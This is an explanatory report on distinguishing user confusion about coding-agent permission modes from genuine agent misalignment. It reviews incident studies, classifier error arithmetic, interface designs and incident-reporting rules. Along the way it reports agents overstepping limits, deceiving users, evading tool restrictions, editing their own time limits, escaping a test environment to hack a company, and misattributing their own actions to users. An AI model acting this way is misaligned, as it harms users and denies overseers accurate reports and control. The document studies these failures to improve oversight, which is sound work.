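METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents, in METR's judgment, deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Because METR included only cases it considered deliberate, the list excludes user confusion by design and can't be used to estimate how often it causes reported incidents.

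The way METR found the cases also prevents any estimate of how often the user's misunderstanding is the cause. Eighteen come from its own capability tests, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from the reports Anthropic publishes with its new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's models account for almost half the list mainly because Anthropic publishes so much about them.

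If METR is right about some of the cases on its list, user confusion doesn't explain every incident. The list also gives some evidence about how much misalignment goes unnoticed. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so someone reading the logs could have caught all of them, though a user looking at an ordinary screen might have missed several. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

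Anthropic's October disclosure, which included the false tip to the Philadelphia police, has a similar limitation. It groups its examples into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. The examples come from Anthropic's own testing and work, where the people in charge know far more about permissions than a typical user does, so even a complete count would be a poor guide to ordinary users' complaints.

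### A study that asks "what if?"

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) attribute causes by asking counterfactual questions. They began with 1,256 cases in the AI Incident Database and used a language model to pick out the 286 that happened at work. They could match 214 of these to specific tasks, such as interpreting laws or keeping patient records.

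They also asked 202 workers what an AI system for such a task should be like, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. If workers wanted a practical system, for example, a language model read the news coverage of the incident and assessed whether the AI was too imaginative and whether a practical one would have avoided the incident. If both were true, the researchers counted the mismatch as having caused the incident. By this method, mismatches caused 83% of the incidents. The researchers then compared the workers' preferences with those of 197 developers, and attributed about three quarters of the mismatches to developers' choices.

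They call these mismatches "misalignment", a much broader category than an agent's disposition to act against what its users want. It includes systems that are too simple for the job. Most of the 83% therefore has little to do with agents acting against their users' wishes, and the database goes back to 2013, well before agents of this kind existed.

The percentage is also easy to reach, because 12 pairs of traits give the model up to 12 chances to find a mismatch, and some of the traits would prevent almost any failure. Greater precision, for example, would prevent invented court cases and nearly every other factual error. The workers surveyed were not the ones in the incidents, so nobody knows whether the people involved wanted a more precise system. The model also has to rely on news articles to judge whether the outcome would have been different, and those articles rarely describe how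 a system was configured.

The design is still useful because coders could apply it to user confusion by also asking whether the incident would have happened if the user had known the mode, the permissions and the connected systems. The shares for the two causes needn't add up to 100%, because an incident may require both a careless agent and a mistaken user, in which case correcting either one prevents it. The result that 83% of incidents depended on the AI's traits is compatible with 83% also having depended on a user's false belief, so subtracting the share of agent failures from 100% doesn't give the share of user confusion.

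### When most flags are false

Researchers who want to sort thousands of reports will have to use a classifier, and even a good one gives misleading totals when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose there are 1,000 reports, and in 50 of them the agent really did disregard a clear limit. The classifier catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. On average, it flags

- 0.80 × 50 = 40 genuine cases
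- 0.05 × 950 = 47.5 others.

Only 40 of the 87.5 flags (46%) are right. Counting every flag as a genuine case would put the share of genuine cases at 8.75%, but the true share is 5%.

It is possible to correct for this if the error rates are known. Let *t* be the true share of genuine cases, *q* the share that the classifier flags, *s* the share of genuine cases it catches, and *f* the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Then

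*q = st + f(1 − t)*, which gives *t = (q − f) / (s − f)*.

In the example, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, the correct answer.

However, the correction is very sensitive to *f*. If the researchers believed that the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of innocent cases, they would get a true share of 7.5%, but at 8% they would get 1%. Estimating *f* well takes many checked cases. If the classifier flagged five of 100 reports known to be innocent, the real rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, and at 11% the formula returns a negative number. With 2,000 checked reports and the same rate of flags, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 6%. Checking that many would be a great deal of work, because someone has to investigate each report properly, with a log and an interview, to know that it is innocent.

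The same arithmetic applies to the posts on X. Opus 4.6 gave a qualifying score to 895 of the 183,420 posts it read, or 0.49%. If it wrongly gave that score to one innocent post in 200, it would produce about 917 false reports, enough to account for all 895. A test on 52 posts can't rule this out. Even if all 52 had been innocent and the model had rejected every one, its error rate on innocent posts could still have been above 5%.

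The reports are unlikely to all be false. Most of the 183,420 posts were probably easy to reject, and the researchers read the highest-scoring incidents themselves. A constant error rate also can't explain the rise over time, because false reports would have grown only as fast as the screened posts. If all 65 incidents in the first month had been false, the same error rate would have produced about 111 in the last month, not 319. But the error rate may have risen as agents spread. More of the posts that involved no disobedience would show an agent editing or deleting something, which is harder to tell from disobedience than a chatbot saying something odd.

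Anthropic faced an extreme version of the problem when it searched for more cases like its cybersecurity incidents. According to Anthropic, the first stage reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. If the review had wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, someone would have had to sort through 920 false alarms to find the four real incidents.

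Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its July search because it overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. The formula corrects for cases that the classifier misclassified, but not for cases that it was never given.

### Who reports what

Even a perfect classifier could only classify the incidents that people report. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, 900 are user confusion and 100 are misalignment. If users report half of the misalignment cases but only 5% of the confusion cases, there will be 50 reports of misalignment and 45 of confusion. Misalignment would then make up 53% of the reports but only 10% of the incidents.

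In general, if confusion is *c* times as common as misalignment, and a case of misalignment is *b* times as likely to be reported, misalignment makes up *b / (b + c)* of all reports:

| | Equally likely to be reported (*b* = 1) | Misalignment 3 times as likely (*b* = 3) | Misalignment 10 times as likely (*b* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common (*c* = 1) | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| Confusion 3 times as common (*c* = 3) | 25% | 50% | 77% |
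| Confusion 9 times as common (*c* = 9) | 10% | 25% | 53% |

A share of about 50% could therefore come from three very different situations in this table. None of the studies discussed here estimates *b*.

There are good reasons to think *b* is above 1. A user who realises they had turned on automatic edits has little to post about and may be embarrassed, while an agent that defied its user makes a much better story. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect their data to over-represent behaviour dramatic enough to motivate a public post.

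But users often don't realise that they were confused, just as pilots can't report losing track of a mode if they never noticed. A user who still believes that plan mode was on has seen what looks like open disobedience, and is about as likely to post about it as someone whose agent really did disobey. Confusion therefore tends to go unreported when the user discovers it, and to be reported as misalignment when they don't. In the example above, all 95 reports could accuse the agent, including the 45 from confused users.

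This also makes the reports harder to classify. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 5% of those 45 reports, it would produce about two false alarms against 40 genuine cases, and 95% of its flags would be correct. But these reports are sincere accounts of an agent overstepping, with matching screenshots. If it wrongly flagged 60% of them, there would be 27 false alarms, and only 60% of its flags would be correct.

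Some misalignment goes unreported too. If an agent conceals what it did, its user may not know there is anything to report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also point out that developers inside companies often can't share transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise that something unusual has happened. These omissions lower *b*, and nobody knows which effect is stronger.

### The range that the evidence allows

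Based on the logs of everyday friction with coding agents, users' unstated mistakes about the mode could account for anywhere from just above zero to about a third of breakdowns. The upper limit rises to about 71% if breakdowns labeled as constraint violations could also be due to such mistakes. The low end seems much more likely, because most of the breakdowns involve problems such as faulty code, false reports of success and misunderstood designs, which a user can't cause by mistaking which mode the agent is in.

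User misunderstanding explains some but not all public reports that an agent went rogue, and the evidence doesn't narrow the share further. Cursor's forum and Ronacher's account of plan mode show that users do hold false beliefs about modes, while METR's cases and Anthropic's replays show that some agents do go past clear limits. The share is probably higher in these reports than in the coding logs, because a confused user would complain that the agent crossed a limit, not that its code was buggy.

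The known biases don't all point the same way:

| Source of bias | Effect on the apparent share of user confusion |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues have no label for false beliefs | Too low |
| Developers' corrections count as evidence against the agent | Too low |
| Users who discover their own mistake rarely report it | Too low |
| METR includes only deliberate acts | Zero by design |
| Agents sometimes conceal what they did | Too high |
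| Companies may keep serious incidents private | Too high |
| Early adopters are overrepresented in the logs and on X | Unclear |

It is hard to tell whether early adopters confuse modes more or less often than other users. They probably understand permission modes better, but they also switch between them more and try new features before the documentation covers them.

Most of the biases make user confusion look rarer than it is, and the first two are built into the best available log study, so published counts probably understate confusion. But none of these studies measures how large the biases are, so they don't show that confusion is the usual explanation. An investigator with a new report shouldn't start with a strong assumption either way. A timestamped record of the permission mode would be better evidence about the incident than any of these percentages.

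## What interface would prevent the confusion or leave evidence of it?

An interface can reduce mode confusion or preserve evidence of what the user saw and wanted, but one design may not do both. A bright label helps a user notice that plan mode has ended, but nobody can later prove it was displayed unless the software recorded it. A written statement of what the agent is allowed to do might prevent very little confusion, but an investigator can read it afterwards without relying on the user's memory.

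### Displaying the current mode

Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, tested mode displays with a text editor in which the same keys either moved the cursor or typed text, depending on the mode. They asked 24 people to edit a document while a second computer kept interrupting them. In some conditions the whole screen turned dark pink in typing mode, and in some, people had to hold down a foot pedal to stay in it.

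Both designs reduced mode errors, but the pedal helped more. The choice between pedal and keyboard explained 11–16% of the variation in errors, compared with 4–5% for the colour. The pedal also helped people get back to work faster after an interruption, while the colour made no significant difference. In a second experiment, 15 experienced users tried a pedal that they pressed once to enter the mode and again to leave it. By the stricter count of errors, this pedal was no better than the keyboard, so the benefit came from having to hold the pedal down to stay in the mode, not from using a foot.

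Holding down a key for an hour while an agent works is impractical. The closest equivalent might be a permission to edit that expires unless the user renews it, but the experiments didn't test this. They do suggest a simpler improvement, a command that always selects plan mode and is therefore safe to repeat. Experienced users in the experiments often pressed Escape an extra time to make sure they had left typing mode, which did no harm. With a key that cycles through the modes, as Shift+Tab does in Claude Code, an extra press would put the user in the wrong mode.

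Woods and Sarter doubt that minor changes to cockpit mode labels would help much. They recommend displays that let pilots see at a glance that something is abnormal. In a planning session, a count of changed files could do this, since it should stay at zero. The mode label should also show whether plan mode blocks edits or only asks the agent not to make them.

### Announcing mode changes

A constant label helps only if the user looks at it. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment by Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter in which 21 flight instructors flew a simulator. Seven were alerted to changes in the automation by visual cues, seven by a vibration on the wrist, and seven by both. Those with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case, the vibration cut the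 response time from about five seconds to two. However, the groups were small, and pilots sometimes missed a vibration while that arm was busy.

Sound can help too. Sellen and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Andrew Monk in which keystrokes that made a different sound in each mode cut mode errors by a third. But such a sound may come too late for an agent's user, because the keystroke that triggers it may already have approved the plan.

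An announcement for a coding agent could read "Left plan mode at 14:02 because you approved the plan." The cause matters as much as the change, since Cursor users have found messages in their sessions that they deny writing. The software would have to record the cause directly rather than rely on the agent's account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a study of approval systems, tested an attack in which an agent changed its stored memory and falsely attributed the change to the user. The attack worked against every design tested because the rules allowed such changes without approval.

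Too many announcements become a nuisance. Woods and Sarter warn against alerts that distract people during more serious tasks, and against adding a new alarm for each problem. If an agent switched modes 20 times an hour, its user would soon learn to ignore the announcements. A sensible interface would announce only changes that give the agent more freedom and record the others silently.

### Enforcing the mode in software

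Users who think that plan mode protects their files are right only if the software blocks every way of changing a file in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56, the model ignored an explicit instruction or the instruction had dropped out of its context. Failures of software protections contributed to 147. In 77 of these, the software restricted the agent's built-in tools but not the shell, so an agent that could not delete a file with a built-in tool could still delete it with a shell command.

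The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with the usual protections, and interrupted the user less.

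A plan mode built this way could let an agent run tests without changing the real files. It would not protect a remote database, recall an email, or undo the leak of a secret. Strict limits can also block legitimate work. When that happens, the software often offers to run the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off entirely.

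### Previewing what an action will affect

Approval prompts often give users little to base a decision on. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex asked for approval to run a shell script.

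*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether more information leads to better decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier copying step.

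Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The fullest screen quoted the user's original limit, named the exact file and recipient, and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps:

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
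| Plus exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's limit and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the additional information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to four more. The preview also depends on software working out the effects correctly, and that software detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test.

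A saved preview is also useful evidence. If the user approved a preview that read "This command will change three files", they can hardly claim that the agent edited in secret, although they may not have read the preview.

### Asking what the user meant

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) treats an agent's arbitrary reading of an underspecified request as a failure to ask. The paper calls this misalignment even when the agent means no harm, so the term covers what would otherwise count as agent error.

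Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks each proposed action that would change something outside the conversation. It asks whether the tool suits the task, whether values such as names and amounts can be traced to the request or to earlier results, and whether the context supports any other action equally well. If *A* is the set of actions that the context supports, action *a* may go ahead only if

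*A = {a}*.

When the user says "let's use it", *A* contains both "put the heading in the plan" and "carry out the plan", so the system would block the agent, and the software could ask the user which they meant. The model that looks for alternatives doesn't see the agent's proposed action, so it is less likely to rationalise that action.

She and colleagues compared this with simply asking a model whether an action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models:

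| Recorded sessions | Simple question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 148 misaligned, mostly from missing information: missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| 62 misaligned office tasks: missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| 34 aligned: stopped unnecessarily | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 326 successful office tasks: stopped | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The system is very good at noticing missing information and less good at noticing other mistakes. The study had only 34 aligned sessions, too few to establish whether the system interrupts people unnecessarily more often. On average, it cost about one cent per session and took between about three and seven and a half seconds with the two models for which the paper gives times.

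Taken literally, the rule would stop an agent constantly, because almost every programming request has several reasonable solutions. She and her colleagues avoid this by exempting content the agent is supposed to compose, such as code. The system can therefore ask whether to start editing, but not what to write. The rule also won't help a user who types a clear request in the wrong mode.

### Stating the scope before the run

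Before an agent starts, users can also write down what it may do. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that enforces limits written in ordinary language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form).

Permission rules that users write in advance may not prevent much overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approving every action and with review by a model. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, report that the study had 113 participants and that the users' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. One likely reason is that the rules covered types of consequence, such as spending money, so a rule that let the agent book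 a ride the user asked for would also let it make an unwanted purchase.

A rule such as "the agent may not change any files" is better as evidence than as protection, because the user wrote it before the session, without knowing how it would end. The software could also compare the rule with the actual settings and warn the user if the session was about to start in auto mode. That would catch the confusion before it did harm and leave a record of it. The rule has to come from the user, though, because a box that the software has already ticked is little evidence of what the user believed.

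Saving the text of the status bar with each action would complement this. It would show what was visible and avoid the privacy problems of recording the whole screen.

### Approval fatigue

The main objection to previews, questions and confirmations is that people stop reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only three of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. That choice also quietly widens what the agent may do, so users who are tired of prompts can cause a later misunderstanding. Zhong and colleagues link 80 of their 290 reports to automatic approval and 31 to prompts that gave the user too little information.

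The experiment by Hossain and colleagues doesn't resolve this objection, because participants made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were harmful. Suppose instead that one request in 100 is harmful and that people otherwise behave as they did in the study. Over 1,000 requests, people would approve about three fewer harmful requests with the fullest screen than with the shortest one. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours deciding, which few would tolerate for long.

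Software should reserve the fullest previews for actions that can't be undone. Among the harmful cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable and 31% were easy to fix. Staging would make more actions easy to fix. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools show more clearly whether an action is reversible and avoid treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

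In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single one at the end, and 77% disagreed that these checkpoints disrupted their work. Checkpoints saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early.

A classifier can decide which actions need human approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. The filter worked well, but Salerno and colleagues report that people explicitly approved most of the overreach in the study. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, since the researchers, not the participants, had labelled them as overreach. Others may not have realised why they were being asked. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated approval fatigue and found that showing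 fewer prompts helps only if the remaining ones are important. Its fatigue model was an assumption, and the experiment with real users suggests that even well-chosen prompts aren't enough unless they explain the problem.

Refusals also need to be more specific. Salerno and colleagues suggest separating "not this action" from "not this approach". If a user rejects a command with an ordinary "Deny" button and the agent tries another way of doing the same thing, it is unclear whether the agent disregarded the user. A button labelled "Don't change these files by any method" would remove that ambiguity.

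### Stopping the agent

The case for a better stop control rests mainly on incidents such as the one involving Summer Yue's inbox. Woods and Sarter criticise systems in which people can only let the machine continue or take over completely, often while the situation is getting worse.

A good stop command would work the same way on every screen and apply to sub-agents and background commands. It would list what had stopped, what was still running and what had already changed. Stopping everything at once can leave a database update half finished, so users may also need a way to let the current action finish and stop the agent before the next one. The software should record when the stop request reached the agent and when each process stopped.

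### When the agent disregards the limit anyway

A clear interface will not change an agent that disregards limits. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked a stranger's project even after reading an explicit prohibition, and a more visible label for its operator would not have stopped it. Software that enforced the prohibition could have, but only on the routes it controlled.

The interface can still make disregard easier to recognise by removing other explanations. For the complaint "I had the agent in plan-only mode and it edited my files", each design could rule out one:

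| Design | What the record contains | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Constant display | "Plan" on the screen at the first edit | The user overlooked a label for another mode |
| Change announcement | A complete list of changes and causes, with no exit from plan mode | The session left plan mode unnoticed |
| Software enforcement | A refusal of every attempted edit | The agent had only a reminder, which it lost |
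| Preview | "This will change three files", which the user rejected | The user approved the edit |
| Question | The user's answer: "change the plan" | The agent had to guess what "let's use it" meant |
| Scope statement | "No file changes", written before the run | The user objected to edits only afterwards |
| Confirmation | No confirmation of a permanent deletion | The user authorised the deletion |
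| Stop control | The stop request reached the agent before the edit | The agent had not yet received it |

These records are only as reliable as the software that makes them, and none of them rules out planted instructions in a file the agent read. But if the agent received the message "Plan mode: no file changes by any method" and then wrote to a file through the shell, the user's belief about the mode could not explain that edit. An investigator would still have to look for planted instructions and replay the session to find out why the agent continued.

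## What should an incident report record?

Software that saves the permission mode with every action provides good evidence, but whoever classifies the incident has to receive it. The main reporting channels focus on the harm and the AI system, and collect much less information about the user.

### What current channels collect

| Channel | Who reports | Deadline | Main contents | Status in December 2026 |
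|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | None | A published account, plus the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties | Voluntary |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who adopts it | None | 29 criteria in eight groups, such as harm, economic context, and task and output | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread cases or critical infrastructure | The system, the incident and its likely cause | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 |
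| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, and optionally the public | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Four items | In force |

The AI Incident Database sorts incidents by categories such as sector and type of harm, so incidents with different causes can receive the same labels. Ezell and colleagues relay an example of two accidents that involved the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms, although one involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. The description "agent deleted files" would likewise cover both a user in the wrong mode and an agent that ignored a prohibition. The OECD's framework is more detailed, but none of its eight groups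 covers what the user believed. With either system, a reader could tell confusion from misalignment only if someone happened to include the evidence in the free text.

Article 73 is stricter about evidence. A provider may file an incomplete report first but must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the software's state but not the user's memory of the incident. The draft template has five sections, including administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. Whether a reader could identify user confusion from the report would depend mostly on how well the provider investigated.

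Article 73 would apply to few complaints about coding agents, because it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and only serious harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The European Commission had expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has since moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect on those systems before then.

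Article 55 is more relevant to the models behind coding agents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate template for these models and notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. A complete chain of events would include a mode change, so this channel is the most likely to reveal user confusion. But Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do a root cause analysis or what information to use.

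The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has the shortest list. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer has to justify the classification but doesn't have to supply the evidence for it. A reader couldn't tell a confused operator from a misaligned agent unless the developer made that distinction in the description.

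The threshold is also very high. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk" has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Deception can count without physical harm, but only if the model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deceiving only the user doesn't count. None of the six incidents examined earlier, from the wiped drive to the false police tip, appears to qualify.

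In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said that this did not meet the threshold either (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends expanding incident reporting, but this proposal is not law.

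Developers and members of the public can report through the same confidential portal, which is linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders can't read either kind because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish yearly totals without names, but no one will be able to use these to re-examine the cause of a particular incident.

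### What Ezell and colleagues would add

Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in every report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it:

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding software, with times and identifiers | Prompts and outside text point to contextual factors, software logs to system factors, and reasoning and actions to all three types |
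| System documentation and access | Exact versions, public documentation and harmless runtime settings | Training details, records of changes and, in serious cases, access to the system | System factors, and whether the incident happens again in a replay |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, functions and access requirements | What the agent did with it, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after | Contextual factors |

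Some of these items would have settled disputed points in earlier cases. A record of changes could show whether an update had introduced a fault like Cursor's bug that ran plans without approval. Details of how the agent got access would show whether the user gave it a token or it found one in an unrelated file, as happened at PocketOS.

Ezell and colleagues recommend linking to archived documentation for tools, and this would work equally well for permission modes. If the manual said on the day of the incident that plan mode blocked edits, a user who believed this had a good reason, even if the company corrected the page a week later.

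### What is missing on the user's side

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to volunteer details the company lacks, in advance or when an incident happens. A report would need five more specific items to identify mode confusion.

The mode shown and the mode in force need separate fields because they can differ, as they did when Claude Code's web and mobile apps showed the wrong mode for some sessions. Also, if a report says only "plan mode", a reader can't tell whether someone copied this from the screen, read it in a log or remembered it.

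The report should also record what the user expected before the event. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with access to a computer through SSH, a way of controlling another machine remotely, that made changes that left the computer unusable. Its user, Buck Shlegeris, had asked it to find and connect to his desktop computer, then walked away and forgot it was running. A complete log would contain his request and every command, but it wouldn't show that he had forgotten about the agent. An investigator who learned this would still need to ask why the agent went beyond connecting, but would know not to treat his silence as consent to the changes.

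Earlier sessions help explain where a user's expectations came from. For example, a log covering only the day OpenClaw emptied Summer Yue's inbox would leave out her weeks of successful tests.

Finally, the report should state who set the permissions. It might have been the user, an employer, a colleague who wrote the project's settings, or the vendor through a default. A developer who never opened the settings can be wrong about the mode without having made any choice, and calling that "user error" would be misleading.

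### Learning from pilots' reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which supplied the reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, already collects this kind of information from pilots. It was set up in response to a crash that involved a false belief about a permission. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood how far their clearance allowed them to descend and hit a mountain. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their airline, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

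The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send NASA a written account, and the form prompts them to include how the problem arose, how they discovered it, and their perceptions, judgements and decisions. Analysts read each report and may phone the reporter for missing details. NASA removes identifying information before adding the report to a public database.

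Pilots can more easily trust NASA with embarrassing mistakes because it doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration does regulate them, but it is barred from using reports made to NASA for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years, among other conditions. The agency can still record the violation.

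A similar service for agents could phone a user within days of an incident and ask what they had expected the agent to have done by the time they came back. A developer who had approved a plan by accident would be more willing to admit it to a neutral body than to an employer or on X.

But ASRS can't show how often anything happens, because reporting is voluntary, and NASA doesn't verify most accounts. The immunity rule also gives pilots a reason to describe a deliberate shortcut as a mistake, and a service that protected only confused users would give users the same incentive. Once names are removed, nobody can match the narrative to a flight recorder. A service for agents would have to obtain the activity log and compare it with the user's account before deleting the details that connect them.

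### When a user's mistake is reportable

Investigators might still close a case once they know that the user pressed the wrong key. US medical device rules don't allow manufacturers to do this. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if user error caused the event. The deadline is 30 days, or five working days in some urgent cases.

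In its guidance on device design, the FDA prefers the term "use error". It applies when someone uses a device differently from how the manufacturer expected, the result differs from what the user expected, a device failure isn't the only cause, and the result is or could be harmful. This definition includes the user's expectation without treating it as a fault. If a developer presses Shift+Tab one time too many and the agent overwrites their work, that would be a use error, even though the software followed its rules.

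For example, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events from 2005 to 2009 involving infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to patients. It concluded that user error might explain some, but that many were related to deficiencies in the pumps' design and engineering, including confusing user interfaces. If manufacturers had left out every case in which a nurse entered the wrong dose, the interface problems would have been much harder to find.

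Like ASRS reports, device reports can't establish how common a problem is. Many events go unreported, the FDA often doesn't know how many people used the device, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The manufacturer may have only a hospital's brief description of what the user did. Making use errors reportable keeps a record of cases that might reveal a design fault, but someone still has to find out what the user saw and expected.

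### A model report

A short form for agents could keep the facts, the user's belief and the causal judgement apart. Here is how an investigator might complete it for the complaint "I had the agent in plan-only mode and it edited my files", with invented details:

| Part | Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Versions | Software 4.1, with the exact model version | Log |
| Facts | Mode in force at the first edit | Auto, since 14:02 | Log |
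| Facts | Mode shown | "auto" in the status bar | Saved screen text |
| Facts | Who set the permissions | The user, by approving the plan with the option that starts auto mode | Log |
| Facts | Limits the agent had received | "Don't change anything yet" at 13:40, still in its context | Model input |
| Facts | Action | Changed six files from 14:06 | Log and file history |
| User's belief | Expectation before the event | "A longer plan to read after lunch" | Interview before the user saw the log |
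| User's belief | Evidence from before the discovery | "Add a section on testing to the plan" at 14:05 | Log |
| User's belief | Earlier sessions | Ten in plan mode, with no file changes | User's account and older logs |
| Causal judgement | Was the user wrong about the mode? | Probably yes | The expectation and the 14:05 message |
| Causal judgement | Did the agent disregard a limit? | Cannot determine | Approving the plan may have cancelled the 13:40 limit |
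| Causal judgement | What could change this? | Replays that repeat the limit after the approval | Not yet run |

If the form had a single "cause" field instead of the two causal questions, whoever filled it in would probably record this incident as user error, and nobody would run the replays.

Anyone who answers "cannot determine" should state the reason, or it will become the easiest answer to give. The reason might be a missing log, conflicting evidence or a test that nobody has run. In the last case, an investigator can still run the test. The user should also complete the belief fields before anyone else enters a judgement.

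### Why companies and users may not fill it in

Activity logs can contain customer data, passwords and private messages, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and giving investigators fuller access. The five items about the user are easier to share, because a mode, a time and a sentence about what someone expected usually reveal little about the content of their work. Earlier sessions can reveal more, but a count like the one in the model report would often be enough.

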